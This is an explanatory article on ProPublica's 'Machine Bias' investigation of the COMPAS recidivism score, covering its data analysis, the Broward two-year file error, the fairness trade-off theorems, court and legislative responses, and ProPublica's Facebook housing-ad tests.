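# ProPublica's "Machine Bias" and its reporting on algorithms

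## How ProPublica tested the COMPAS risk score

In May 2016, the US newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigative article by Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson, Surya Mattu and Lauren Kirchner. The article examines COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a set of commercial scores meant to show how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. The reporters compared the scores of several thousand people in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the following two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants had received a higher-risk label almost twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company that sells COMPAS, rejected the analysis, and the dispute helped launch the academic study of fairness in algorithms. ProPublica later investigated software used in advertising, pricing, renting, health insurance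 and government.

ProPublica does only investigative reporting and relies mainly on donations. Paul Steiger, a former managing editor of The Wall Street Journal, set it up with money from the Sandler Foundation and other philanthropies. The founding announcement, *New Non-Profit Investigative News Organization to Be Led by Paul Steiger* (2007), gave an annual budget of $10 million and a planned staff of 24 full-time reporters and editors. ProPublica began publishing in 2008. Its editorial staff now numbers more than 180, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). This funding suited the COMPAS story, which was slow and costly to report. Angwin says in *What journalists can do to hold algorithms to account* that the team had to hire a lawyer to get the scores and then spent six months checking criminal records. Few newspapers would have paid for that work without knowing whether it would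 produce a story.

Angwin had run a privacy investigations team at The Wall Street Journal. Larson was ProPublica's data editor, Mattu a contributing researcher who had worked as an engineer at Bell Labs, and Kirchner a senior reporting fellow. The four and engagement editor Terry Parris Jr. were finalists for the 2017 Pulitzer Prize in Explanatory Reporting. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* citation covers their work on criminal justice, online shopping and social media, and praises them for making "tangible the abstract world of algorithms". The prize went to the Panama Papers.

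### The score and the county

Northpointe, now called equivant, bases its scores on 137 questions, some answered by defendants and the rest from criminal records. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reports that the company gave the reporters the basics of its formula the day before publication. It told them that the formula includes education and employment, but withheld the exact calculation as proprietary.

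In Broward County, pretrial staff go through the questionnaire with a defendant, usually on the day the defendant is jailed or the day after. The software then returns at least three scores from 1 to 10, for recidivism, violence and failure to appear in court. Northpointe calls 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". The county uses the scores mainly when deciding whether to release or hold someone before trial. Public defenders there told Angwin that they had never heard of the scores, she recalls in ProPublica's *How We Decided to Test Racial Bias in Algorithms*.

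In 2014 Eric Holder, then US Attorney General, warned that risk scores might bring bias into the courts and asked the US Sentencing Commission to study them. The commission did not, so ProPublica ran its own study. The article opens with two petty thefts. Brisha Borden, who is Black and was 18, took a child's bicycle and scooter with a friend. She had juvenile misdemeanours on her record and scored 8. Vernon Prater, who is white and was 41, shoplifted tools. He had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery and scored 3. Two years later Borden had no new charges and Prater was in prison for a large theft. Any imperfect score will produce such pairs, so the evidence is in the thousands of other cases.

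### From public records to a data file

The reporters chose Broward because it is large, uses COMPAS before trial and is in a state with strong open-records laws. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the sheriff's office provided scores for all 18,610 people it had scored in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica discarded scores from parole, probation and other later stages, which left 11,757 people scored before trial.

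To check whether the predictions came true, ProPublica downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by first name, last name and date of birth. Researchers at Florida State University had used the same technique in a 2010 validation study of COMPAS. Matching this way produces errors when a clerk mistypes a name or date. ProPublica checked a random sample of 400 cases and found errors in 3.75% of them, plus or minus 1.8 percentage points.

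ProPublica defined recidivism as a new criminal charge within two years, for an offence committed after the one that led to the score. It left out traffic tickets, some municipal violations, arrests for missing a court date, and charges filed late for older crimes. The two-year window came from Northpointe's guide for practitioners. The measure depends on what police and prosecutors did, so it misses undetected crimes and counts arrests of innocent people.

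To count errors, ProPublica had to decide which scores on the 10-point scale amounted to a prediction of reoffending. It treated scores of 5 and up as "higher risk" because Northpointe's guide said that medium and high scores attract more interest from supervision agencies than low ones. That choice is debatable, since a "medium" score is hardly a forecast of crime, so ProPublica also ran the test counting only scores of 8 to 10. Fewer people were then wrongly labeled, but the ratio between the races grew. The label was wrongly applied to 16% of Black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 5% of white defendants who did not.

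### The error rates

ProPublica used a table of 7,214 people, the "two-year file", for its main comparison. Most later research also starts from this file. These are the file's counts for Black and white defendants.

| Group | Did not reoffend, low | Did not reoffend, higher risk | Reoffended, low | Reoffended, higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 990 | 805 | 532 | 1,369 |
| White | 1,139 | 349 | 461 | 505 |

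Everything in the dispute comes from dividing these eight numbers in different ways.

| Rate | Definition | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of the whole group that reoffended | 1,901 / 3,696 = 51% | 966 / 2,454 = 39% |
| False positive rate | Among people who did not reoffend, share with a higher-risk label | 805 / 1,795 = 45% | 349 / 1,488 = 23% |
| False negative rate | Among people who reoffended, share with a low-risk label | 532 / 1,901 = 28% | 461 / 966 = 48% |
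| Positive predictive value | Among people with a higher-risk label, share who reoffended | 1,369 / 2,174 = 63% | 505 / 854 = 59% |

ProPublica based its case on the false positive and false negative rates. Among defendants who were not charged again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were far more likely than Black ones to have been labelled lower risk. COMPAS therefore lacked error rate balance, which requires both rates to be the same for every group. It came much closer to predictive parity, which requires that the same share of defendants labelled higher risk reoffend in every group, and Northpointe based its defence on that.

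The article described the score's overall accuracy loosely. It called the score "somewhat more accurate than a coin flip" because 61% of the people labeled higher risk went on to reoffend. That figure is the score's positive predictive value. If the labels had been assigned by coin flip, it would have been about 45%, the reoffense rate for everyone in the file. The score's accuracy in the ordinary sense, the share of all 7,214 people it classified correctly, was 65%.

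The same caution applies to the figure for violent crime, which surprised Angwin so much that she had Larson recalculate it four times. Only 20% of the people labelled higher risk for violence later committed a violent offence. That is a poor basis for locking anyone up, but it is well above the 11% rate for all defendants in that table, so the score held some information. The racial gap appeared here too, with false positive rates of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants.

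### The regression behind "45 percent"

Black defendants in Broward had longer records on average and reoffended more often, so a raw gap in labels could simply reflect those differences. ProPublica tried to adjust for them with a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how each factor shifts the odds of an outcome while the others stay fixed. The outcome was a higher-risk label, and the factors were race, sex, age band, number of prior offences, whether the charge was a felony or a misdemeanour, and whether the person reoffended. The model covered 6,172 people, fewer than the two-year file, because the analysis required details of each person's case.

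ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get the label, with these factors held equal. The coefficient for "Black" in the model is 0.477. Coefficients in a logistic regression are logarithms of odds ratios, so the odds of a higher-risk label are e^0.477 = 1.61 times as high for a Black defendant. Odds are not probabilities, however, and the conversion depends on the starting point. ProPublica started from the model's reference defendant: a white man aged 25 to 45, with no prior offences, on a felony charge, who did not reoffend. The model's constant, −1.526, gives him this chance of the label:

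e^−1.526 / (1 + e^−1.526) ≈ 0.18

For an otherwise identical Black man, the exponent is −1.526 + 0.477 = −1.049 and the chance is 0.26. Dividing the unrounded chances gives 1.45, which is the source of "45 percent more likely".

So the famous number describes an increase from about 18% to about 26% for one type of defendant. If both men had five prior offences, each adding 0.269 to the log-odds in the model, their chances would be 45% and 57%, a relative increase of about 26%, although the odds ratio would still be 1.61. The article's 77 percent figure for the violence score comes from the same conversion, with a reference defendant whose chance of the label is only about 10%. Age mattered more than race in both models. By the same method, a defendant under 25 was 2.5 times as likely as a middle-aged one to get a higher-risk label for general recidivism.

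A regression like this can adjust only for factors in the data, which lacked most of the answers to the COMPAS questionnaire. The coefficient for race will therefore also reflect the effect of any missing answer that differs between Black and white defendants, such as employment or drug use. The regression shows a racial difference that the recorded factors do not explain, but it cannot show that Northpointe's formula uses race as an input.

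### An error in the two-year file

For three years, researchers used ProPublica's tables largely unchanged. Then Matias Barenstein, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission working in a personal capacity, plotted the people in the two-year file by the date of their COMPAS screening. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that the file wrongly included 998 people.

The criminal records ran to the start of April 2016, so nobody the county scored after 1 April 2014 had a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica correctly dropped these people if they had not reoffended, but kept them if they had. As a result, everyone in the file who was scored after that date is a reoffender. For example, a defendant scored in November 2014 and charged again in 2015 stayed in the file, while one scored the same month who had a clean record for the 17 months available was dropped.

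Removing the 998 people leaves 6,216 and lowers the base rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The positive predictive value falls from 61% to 52%, so nearly half of the people labeled higher-risk did not reoffend. It falls from 63% to 55% for Black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants.

The gap in false positive rates does not change. Those rates use only people who did not reoffend, and the mistake added none of them, so they stay at 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. The false negative rates could have changed, but the 998 had received low and higher-risk labels in almost the same proportions as the other reoffenders. The rate stays at 28% for Black defendants and rises by about one point for white defendants. ProPublica's central finding still holds, but any study that took a base rate or a predictive value from the file needs correcting. Barenstein points out that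 Northpointe used the same data in its published critique and also missed the problem.

### How well COMPAS predicts, and whether people do better

Accuracy at a single cutoff depends on where the cutoff is, so researchers often report the AUC instead. This is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. ProPublica calculated a similar measure that also accounts for when people reoffended, and got 0.66 for the 10-point scores. Northpointe's own study had reported 0.68. Both are slightly below 0.70, which Northpointe cited as the usual threshold for satisfactory accuracy.

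In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, then at Dartmouth College, tested whether COMPAS predicted reoffending better than untrained people could. They took 1,000 defendants from the Broward data and wrote a short description of each, giving sex, age, current charge and criminal record but not race. Four hundred people recruited online each judged 50 defendants and learned after every answer whether it was right. With 20 people voting on each defendant, the majority was correct 67% of the time, against 65% for COMPAS on the same cases. Although the volunteers weren't told anyone's race, their false positive rate was 37% for Black defendants and 27% for white defendants. Dressel and Farid then fitted a simple model using only age and number of prior convictions, and it also matched COMPAS's accuracy.

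In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant disputed the description of COMPAS as a tool with 137 inputs. The company said that most of those items assess a defendant's needs and that the risk score uses only six inputs. It also suspected that the two-input model had been fitted and tested on the same people, which would make the model look more accurate than it was. In fact, Dressel and Farid had tested it on defendants held back from the fitting, though all of them came from one county. Finally, the company argued that a tie with the crowd confirmed the quality of COMPAS. That may be so, but a county might question paying for the software when a model using two numbers the county already has on file did equally well.

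Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020, and their results suggest that the 2018 tie owed a good deal to the experiment's set-up. Under conditions like the original ones, they got nearly the same result. In three other datasets, statistical models predicted better than people. The difference was especially large when participants weren't told after each case whether they had been right, and models also did better when the descriptions held more detail. These conditions are closer to a courtroom's, because a judge setting bail has plenty of detail and rarely finds out promptly how the last decision turned out.

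Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) criticized secrecy in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* and tried to reconstruct part of the COMPAS formula from the Broward data. Northpointe's documentation describes a weighted sum in which age has a linear effect. Rudin and colleagues looked at the lowest raw score at each age, reasoning that only age contributes to these scores. They found that the effect was not linear, since the lowest score fell by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.032 a year from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 a year after 50. After subtracting this age effect, they found no clear need for race to explain the rest of the score, and concluded that ProPublica's regression was invalid because it assumed that age had a linear effect.

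That last step is hasty. ProPublica's published regression sorts people into three age bands, so it does not assume that the effect of age is linear. But the bands are wide enough to put a man of 26 and a man of 44 together, so the coefficient for race could still include some of the effect of age. Rudin and colleagues concede that nobody outside the company can verify their reconstruction. They had no data for two groups of questions used in the general score, one on work and education and the other on drug use.

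Two of their other results do not depend on the reconstruction. A model that uses only age is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure, which suggests that the gap in error rates does not require an elaborate or secret formula. Many people in the file also have a long criminal history but a low score. Those scores could be correct, or they could come from typing errors or faulty calculations, and a defendant has no way to find out which. Their documentation table also helps clarify the dispute over the number of inputs. It lists three groups of questions for the general score, 26 items in all, plus two ages, which is far fewer than 137 but well above what the phrase "six inputs" suggests.

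### The file as a benchmark

ProPublica put its database and calculations online with the story, as *Data and analysis for 'Machine Bias'*, which allowed Barenstein to find the mistake. The data also became a standard test for machine-learning methods meant to make predictions fairer. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) reviewed 558 articles on fairness from 2014 to mid-2021 and counted 81 uses of the COMPAS data. Only Adult, a table of incomes from the 1994 US census survey, had more, with 118.

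In 2021 Bao, Zhou and colleagues argued in *It's COMPASlicated* that the data make a poor benchmark. A benchmark needs correct answers to score against, but the file records only arrests, which depend on where police patrol and whom they stop. A method that equalises error rates on such data has therefore equalised them against unreliable answers. Outcomes are also missing systematically, because people in jail are unlikely to be rearrested and judges may treat people of different races differently when deciding whom to detain. A bail decision concerns the weeks or months before trial, but the file's two-year window includes arrests long after the case has closed. Fairer predictions also do not guarantee fairer decisions, since judges are often free to ignore the score.

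Fabris and colleagues also object that the table lists people's criminal histories next to obvious identifiers, which makes those people trivial to identify.

Most studies train a few models on the file and compare them, but *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that the error rates for each group vary greatly from one such model to another. Averaging over many models shrank the gap in false positives to between 1.8% and 3%. Some published gains in fairness may therefore be due to luck in which models were compared. The finding concerns new models trained on the data and doesn't change the 21-point gap in COMPAS's own labels.

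Researchers still use the COMPAS data despite these criticisms. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts the objections of Bao and colleagues but uses the data anyway, because the method it improves on was presented using the same data. Each new comparison gives the next researcher the same reason to use it. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, uses data on 6,172 Broward defendants in one of eight tests of a technique that sets a separate cut-off for each group.

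Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) were more careful with the data's contents in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They had 48 lay people make mock parole decisions, and copied each criminal history across every combination of race and sex to keep the original data's imbalances out of the experiment. To illustrate the procedure, their paper shows a sample record from the original file, including a full name.

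## Whether the COMPAS findings show racial bias

Northpointe replied in July 2016 with a 37-page paper by William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan of its research department. They reanalysed ProPublica's data and found no racial bias. In equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, which introduces the paper, the company "unequivocally rejects" ProPublica's conclusion. Both sides accepted most of the numbers but disagreed about which ones count as evidence of bias.

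### Northpointe's rebuttal

The company relied on two results. The AUC was about 0.69 for both Black and white defendants, so COMPAS ranked people about equally well within each group. The positive predictive values were also close, at 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, so a higher-risk label indicated roughly the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups.

The AUC result is weaker evidence against racial bias than it looks. Each AUC compares defendants only with others of the same race, so a formula that added a point to every Black defendant's score would leave both figures almost unchanged. The predictive values are a better defence of COMPAS because the extra point would change them.

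Northpointe also found a mistake in *Machine Bias*. A table in the article had a row for people "labelled higher risk" who did not reoffend, with 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. Most readers would take these as shares of the people who got the label. Those shares are 37% for Black defendants and 41% for white defendants. ProPublica had printed the false positive rates instead. It repeated the mistake in its general reply to Northpointe, writing that 45% of "black, higher risk defendants were misclassified".

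Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, three criminologists with no stake in COMPAS, agreed with Northpointe on the main point. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, they tested calibration, the standard check for bias in educational and psychological testing, by comparing rearrest rates for Black and white defendants at the same COMPAS risk level.

| COMPAS level | Any rearrest, white | Any rearrest, Black | Violent rearrest, white | Violent rearrest, Black |
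|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% | 9% | 13% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% | 22% | 27% |
| High | 73% | 75% | 38% | 47% |

Black defendants were rearrested slightly more often than white defendants at the same COMPAS risk level. If COMPAS had exaggerated their risk, they should have been rearrested less often. In a regression that also included age and sex, each extra point on the 10-point scale was associated with about 30% higher odds of rearrest, and adding race to the model made no significant difference.

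The other objections from Flores and colleagues are less convincing. They argue that a sample of pretrial defendants cannot fairly test the recidivism scales, because Northpointe designed them for people on probation or parole. But Broward County was using the scores on pretrial defendants, so any errors would affect those defendants. They also object that ProPublica grouped medium scores with high ones, but when they counted only high scores, the relative gap in false positive rates widened, as it had in ProPublica's own check.

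### ProPublica's reply

ProPublica answered each technical criticism. It conceded a minor fault, that time intervals overlapped for four of 10,985 people, and defended the rest. Northpointe had complained that ProPublica ignored the difference in base rates. ProPublica pointed to its regression, which adjusted for reoffending, and to its likelihood ratios, which were 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants. From these it concluded that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with a higher score.

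That is wrong, and ProPublica's own table has the correct figures: 59% of white defendants with the label reoffended, against 63% of Black defendants. The likelihood ratio is the share of reoffenders who got the label, divided by the share of non-reoffenders who got it. It tells you how much the label should change an estimate of someone's risk, but the final estimate also depends on the starting point, which is the base rate. In terms of odds:

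odds after the label = odds before the label × likelihood ratio

Black defendants: 1.059 × 1.606 = 1.70, or a 63% chance

White defendants: 0.649 × 2.229 = 1.45, or a 59% chance

The starting odds are the base rates of 51% and 39%, expressed as odds. The label raises the odds more for a white defendant, but from a lower starting point.

ProPublica made a similar claim about its survival model, which accounts for how long people went before reoffending. High-scoring white defendants reoffended at 3.61 times the rate of low-scoring white defendants, while the ratio for Black defendants was 2.99. ProPublica took the smaller ratio as support for its view that high-scoring Black defendants were less risky than comparable white ones. But the model's coefficients are 0.279 for Black defendants and a further −0.190 for Black defendants with high scores. Together these give e^0.089, so high-scoring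 Black defendants reoffended at about 1.09 times the rate of high-scoring white defendants. The ratio of 2.99 is smaller because low-scoring Black defendants also reoffended more than low-scoring white defendants.

In December 2016 ProPublica wrote that white defendants labelled low risk were far more likely to face new charges than Black defendants with similarly low scores. But in its table, 29% of white defendants labelled low risk faced new charges, compared with 35% of Black defendants.

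ProPublica's better argument was that COMPAS's mistakes were more often too harsh for Black defendants and too lenient for white defendants. COMPAS labelled 59% of Black defendants higher risk, but 51% reoffended. It labelled 35% of white defendants higher risk, but 39% reoffended. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a system could be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view but biased from the defendant's.

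The mismatch between 59% and 51% does not prove that the scores were inflated. The label records only whether someone's score is above a cutoff, so the share of people above it need not equal the share who reoffend. If every member of a group had a 51% chance of reoffending and the cutoff were 50%, a perfectly accurate score would put the whole group above it.

### Why both sides could be right

In Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova gave a short equation that explains how both sets of numbers can come from the same scores. Take a group of N people with base rate p. There are pN reoffenders, and the tool correctly labels pN × (1 − FNR) of them higher risk, where FNR is the false negative rate. It wrongly labels (1 − p)N × FPR of the others, where FPR is the false positive rate. If PPV is the positive predictive value, wrong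 labels divided by correct ones must equal (1 − PPV)/PPV:

(1 − p) × FPR / [p × (1 − FNR)] = (1 − PPV) / PPV

Rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.60 and an FNR of 0.35 for both groups. With the Broward base rates, the false positive rates must then be:

Black defendants: 0.51/0.49 × 0.40/0.60 × 0.65 ≈ 45%

White defendants: 0.39/0.61 × 0.40/0.60 × 0.65 ≈ 28%

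The calculation does not depend on how the tool works. If two groups have different base rates, an imperfect tool that labels at least some people correctly and has the same predictive value for both groups must have a different false positive rate, false negative rate, or both for each group.

Equalising one error rate may make another much worse. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white level, while also holding predictive value at the white level, would raise their false negative rate from 28% to about 70%. The alternative is to give up equal predictive values by requiring a higher score for Black defendants than for white defendants to get the same label. She tried this with the Broward data for ProPublica's December article and got similar error rates for both groups, with predictive values of 69% for Black defendants and 59% for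 white defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for scores that are probabilities, without a cutoff. It concerns three conditions: the score must be calibrated within each group, the average score must be the same in both groups among people who reoffend, and it must also be the same among people who do not. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

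The proof is short in outline. Let x be the average score of non-reoffenders and y the average score of reoffenders. Calibration means that a group's average score equals its base rate:

(1 − p)x + py = p

Each group gives a straight line, and the other two conditions require x and y to be the same for both groups. If the base rates differ, the lines cross only at x = 0 and y = 1, where the score predicts perfectly who will reoffend. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that coming close to all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, and they note that the result applies equally to human judges. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows that a calibrated score can equalise only one kind of error across groups, and that a method that does so is no better than randomising some of an existing tool's predictions.

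The theorems do not show that COMPAS is unbiased. Chouldechova's identity holds for every labelling tool, including one rigged against Black defendants, so satisfying it is not evidence of fairness. The theorems also do not settle which condition matters most, how large a gap is acceptable, or whether the measured base rates reflect actual crime. ProPublica's headline finding in December was that the disparity was inevitable given the test's design. This is true of a test with equal predictive values, but it is hard to reconcile with the earlier suggestion that the disparity was itself a sign of something wrong with the formula.

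### Do unequal error rates matter?

Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel at Stanford think error rates are a poor test of fairness. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), they prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then apply one threshold to everyone. For example, if preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining someone does harm, a judge should detain people whose risk is at least 50%, whatever their race.

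Applying the same cutoff to groups with different levels of risk usually produces unequal error rates. Suppose everybody has either a 20% or a 60% chance of reoffending, and the score gives each person's risk correctly. Group A has 50 people at each risk level. With a cutoff of 50%, 20 of its 60 non-reoffenders get the higher-risk label, a false positive rate of 33%. Group B has 20 people at 60% and 80 at 20%, so 8 of its 72 non-reoffenders get the label, or 11%. The false positive rate is three times as high in group A, even though the scores are accurate and the cutoff is the same. Changing the cutoffs to close the gap would mean releasing riskier people from one group or detaining safer people from the other.

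The philosopher Robert Long reaches a similar conclusion in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), which argues that equal false positive rates do not measure fairness. Talk of a "tradeoff" between calibration and equal false positive rates assumes that both capture something important about fairness.

Calibration is not enough to make a score fair either, as Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge. A bank could score applicants by neighbourhood alone, ignore their incomes and credit records, and refuse creditworthy people who live in poor areas. Its scores would still be calibrated by race if Black and white residents of each neighbourhood defaulted equally often. COMPAS was also not calibrated by sex in Broward County, where women with a score of 7 reoffended less than 50% of the time and men with the same score more than 60%. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but the county did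 not use it.

The case for caring about unequal error rates is based on what happens to people after they are labelled. Chouldechova considered a policy in which people labelled higher risk get the longest permitted penalty and everyone else gets the shortest. Among people who would not reoffend, the racial difference in average penalty then equals the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the label added a year in jail, the Broward rates would mean that Black defendants who would not reoffend spent about 11 more weeks in jail, on average, than white defendants who would not reoffend. Nathan Srebro, a computer scientist and co-author of a rival proposal to equalise error rates, told ProPublica that without equal error rates, one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty".

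The harm from a false positive depends on how the score is used, and it may benefit someone if a high score leads to drug treatment or other help. Chouldechova also found that differences in criminal history explain only part of the gap in false positives. With age, sex, prior offences and charge held fixed, the odds of a false positive were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants. This does not fully rebut Corbett-Davies and Goel, since people who match on those few factors may still differ in risk. But a group's higher average risk is a poor reason to keep a defendant in jail longer if that person would not have reoffended.

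All these calculations treat rearrest as reoffending. Police solve fewer than half of violent crimes and about a fifth of property crimes, according to the FBI figures Chouldechova cites, so some of the people counted as non-reoffenders surely did reoffend. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing. Calibration is then misleading too, because Black and white defendants with the same score would be rearrested equally often even though the Black defendants had committed fewer crimes.

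This seems to be the strongest objection to Northpointe's defence, and the Broward data cannot settle it. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that minor drug arrests are skewed, and suggest predicting arrests for violent crime instead, which researchers believe are less skewed. In the criminologists' table, Black defendants were still rearrested for violent crime more often than white defendants at every risk level. This is some evidence that skewed arrests do not account for the whole difference, but it depends on the assumption that arrests for violent crime are less skewed.

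### Does fairness cost accuracy?

If a court changes the cutoffs to equalise errors, it will release some people whom the score rates as dangerous. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) found that this could substantially reduce public safety in Broward County. Two papers published in 2026 question that conclusion in different ways.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that fairness constraints appear to reduce accuracy because predictions are scored against biased rearrest data. If those data exaggerate the risk of Black defendants, a constraint that lowers their scores may make predictions of actual crime more accurate, even though it makes predictions of arrest less accurate. This is plausible, but it depends on how skewed the arrests are, and nobody has a reliable record of who committed crimes to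 compare them with.

They also claim that COMPAS worsens the bias in its data, but they mistakenly describe ProPublica's file as the tool's training dataset. The file holds scores that COMPAS had already produced, so a comparison with it cannot separate the bias in Northpointe's original data from any bias that its formula added.

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, offer a more general result. They consider scores that are accurate probabilities for the population as a whole, though perhaps not for each group, and prove that:

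error imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × difference in group share

Both terms on the left are weighted averages. The "difference in group share" is one group's share of reoffenders minus its share of non-reoffenders. In the two-year file, Black defendants make up 66% of the Black and white reoffenders and 55% of the non-reoffenders, a difference of about 0.12. The right-hand side is zero only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, so the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues follows as a special case.

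An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged therefore only exchanges one kind of unfairness for another, while better prediction reduces the total. This is compatible with the 2017 result, because Corbett-Davies and his co-authors took the available information as given and asked what would be lost by imposing a fairness rule, whereas Elzayn and Goldin ask what happens when predictions improve. However, unfairness in opposite directions can cancel out in Elzayn and Goldin's total, so a small total does not guarantee that either group is treated well.

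Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, now thinks the debate is too narrow. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2026), he asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Would it then be just to jail people for crimes they have not committed? A defendant might still object to being detained because of a forecast, or to a score that is hard to understand and challenge. Narayanan regards error rates as useful warning signs that a system may be discriminatory, but not as constraints for engineers to satisfy. This seems right about COMPAS, since equal error rates would not help a defendant whose score is based on a typing error.

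### What courts and legislatures did

The Wisconsin Supreme Court decided *State v. Loomis* within days of Northpointe's rebuttal. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing police and driving a car without its owner's consent, and the judge had mentioned his high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a secret formula and that the tool wrongly took account of his sex. The court upheld the sentence. It accepted the use of sex because including it made predictions more accurate, but did not rule on whether this violated equal protection, since Loomis had not raised that claim.

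The court did limit what judges may do with the scores. They may not use one to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give other reasons for the sentence. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must also carry written warnings:

- The formula is a trade secret, so the report cannot explain how the software calculated the score.
- The score describes groups of similar offenders and cannot identify a particular person as high risk.
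- Nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need regular checking as populations change.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS to help corrections departments manage offenders, not for sentencing.

The opinion cited ProPublica's analysis in its discussion of race. The warnings are of limited practical help, though, because a judge learns that the score might be too high for a Black defendant but not by how much or whether to discount it. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

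States have since taken different approaches to risk assessment. California passed a law in 2018 to replace cash bail with risk assessments, but voters rejected it in a 2020 referendum. In 2019, Idaho required the makers of pretrial tools to open their data and documentation to the public, and barred them from citing trade secrecy to withhold this material from defendants. Illinois abolished cash bail in 2023 and allows judges to consult risk tools, but not to deny release on the basis of a score alone. These rules mostly concern transparency and the weight judges may give a score, and do not specify whether tools should have equal error rates or equal predictive values across racial groups.

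COMPAS remained in use after the controversy. Broward officials told ProPublica in December 2016 that they had not changed how they used the scores, and Cofone and Khern-am-nuai still describe the tool as widely used in 2026.

ProPublica's article also became an example in the debate over which AI risks deserve attention. The researcher Kate Crawford cited it in a June 2016 New York Times essay, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, and argued that fears of machines threatening humanity distracted from the discrimination that software was already causing. Brian Christian's 2020 book *The Alignment Problem* instead treats the COMPAS dispute and the long-term safety of AI as related cases of the same difficulty, which is getting a system to do what people want when they can specify and measure only part of it.

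## Testing platforms and prices from the outside

ProPublica could check COMPAS because Florida's open-records law gave it access to the scores. Facebook, Amazon and most insurers have no duty to open their systems to reporters. Reporters test these companies' software by acting as customers. They place an ad or ask for a price, change one detail, and compare the results over many tries. They don't need permission, but they learn only how the system handles their own requests. They have to find out some other way how it treats everyone else, and why.

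### Buying housing ads on Facebook

In October 2016 Angwin and Terry Parris Jr. bought an ad through Facebook's self-service portal. They aimed it at people looking for a house and excluded anyone Facebook had labeled with an African American, Asian American or Hispanic "ethnic affinity". Facebook approved it in 15 minutes. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 bans housing ads that indicate a preference based on race, religion, sex or several other characteristics. John Relman, a civil rights lawyer, told ProPublica that the exclusion options were "massively illegal".

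Facebook's Steve Satterfield answered that an affinity is not a race. The company did not ask members their race but inferred affinities from the pages and posts they liked. An advertiser might exclude the Hispanic group from an English-language campaign to compare it with one in Spanish. Facebook's menu nonetheless listed affinities under "Demographics", and the company said it would move them. ProPublica had placed its test ad in Facebook's housing categories, but the ad did not offer a home, as the newsroom clarified. The test therefore showed that the portal let advertisers exclude people by something very close to race, but not that Facebook would approve an illegal housing ad.

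Two weeks later Facebook promised to end ethnic filters for housing, job and credit ads, according to *Facebook tweaks race-based ad targeting policy* (2016). In February 2017 it announced an automated system to catch such ads. Other advertisers in those three fields would have to certify that they were obeying the law.

ProPublica tested the fix that November with ads for a fictional apartment. The first used the same targeting as the year before, and Facebook approved it within minutes. The only changes the reporters could find were that Facebook had renamed "Ethnic Affinity" to "Multicultural Affinity" and moved it to "Behaviors". They then bought dozens of rental ads that excluded other protected groups, such as Jews, Spanish speakers and people interested in wheelchair ramps. Facebook approved them all, and only an ad excluding people interested in Islam took longer than three minutes.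 Another ad targeted only Brooklyn ZIP codes (US postcodes) where most residents were white, which excludes people by race without naming it. The promised certification screen never appeared. ProPublica generally forbids impersonation, but it decided that the public interest justified it in this case, and it deleted each ad after approval.

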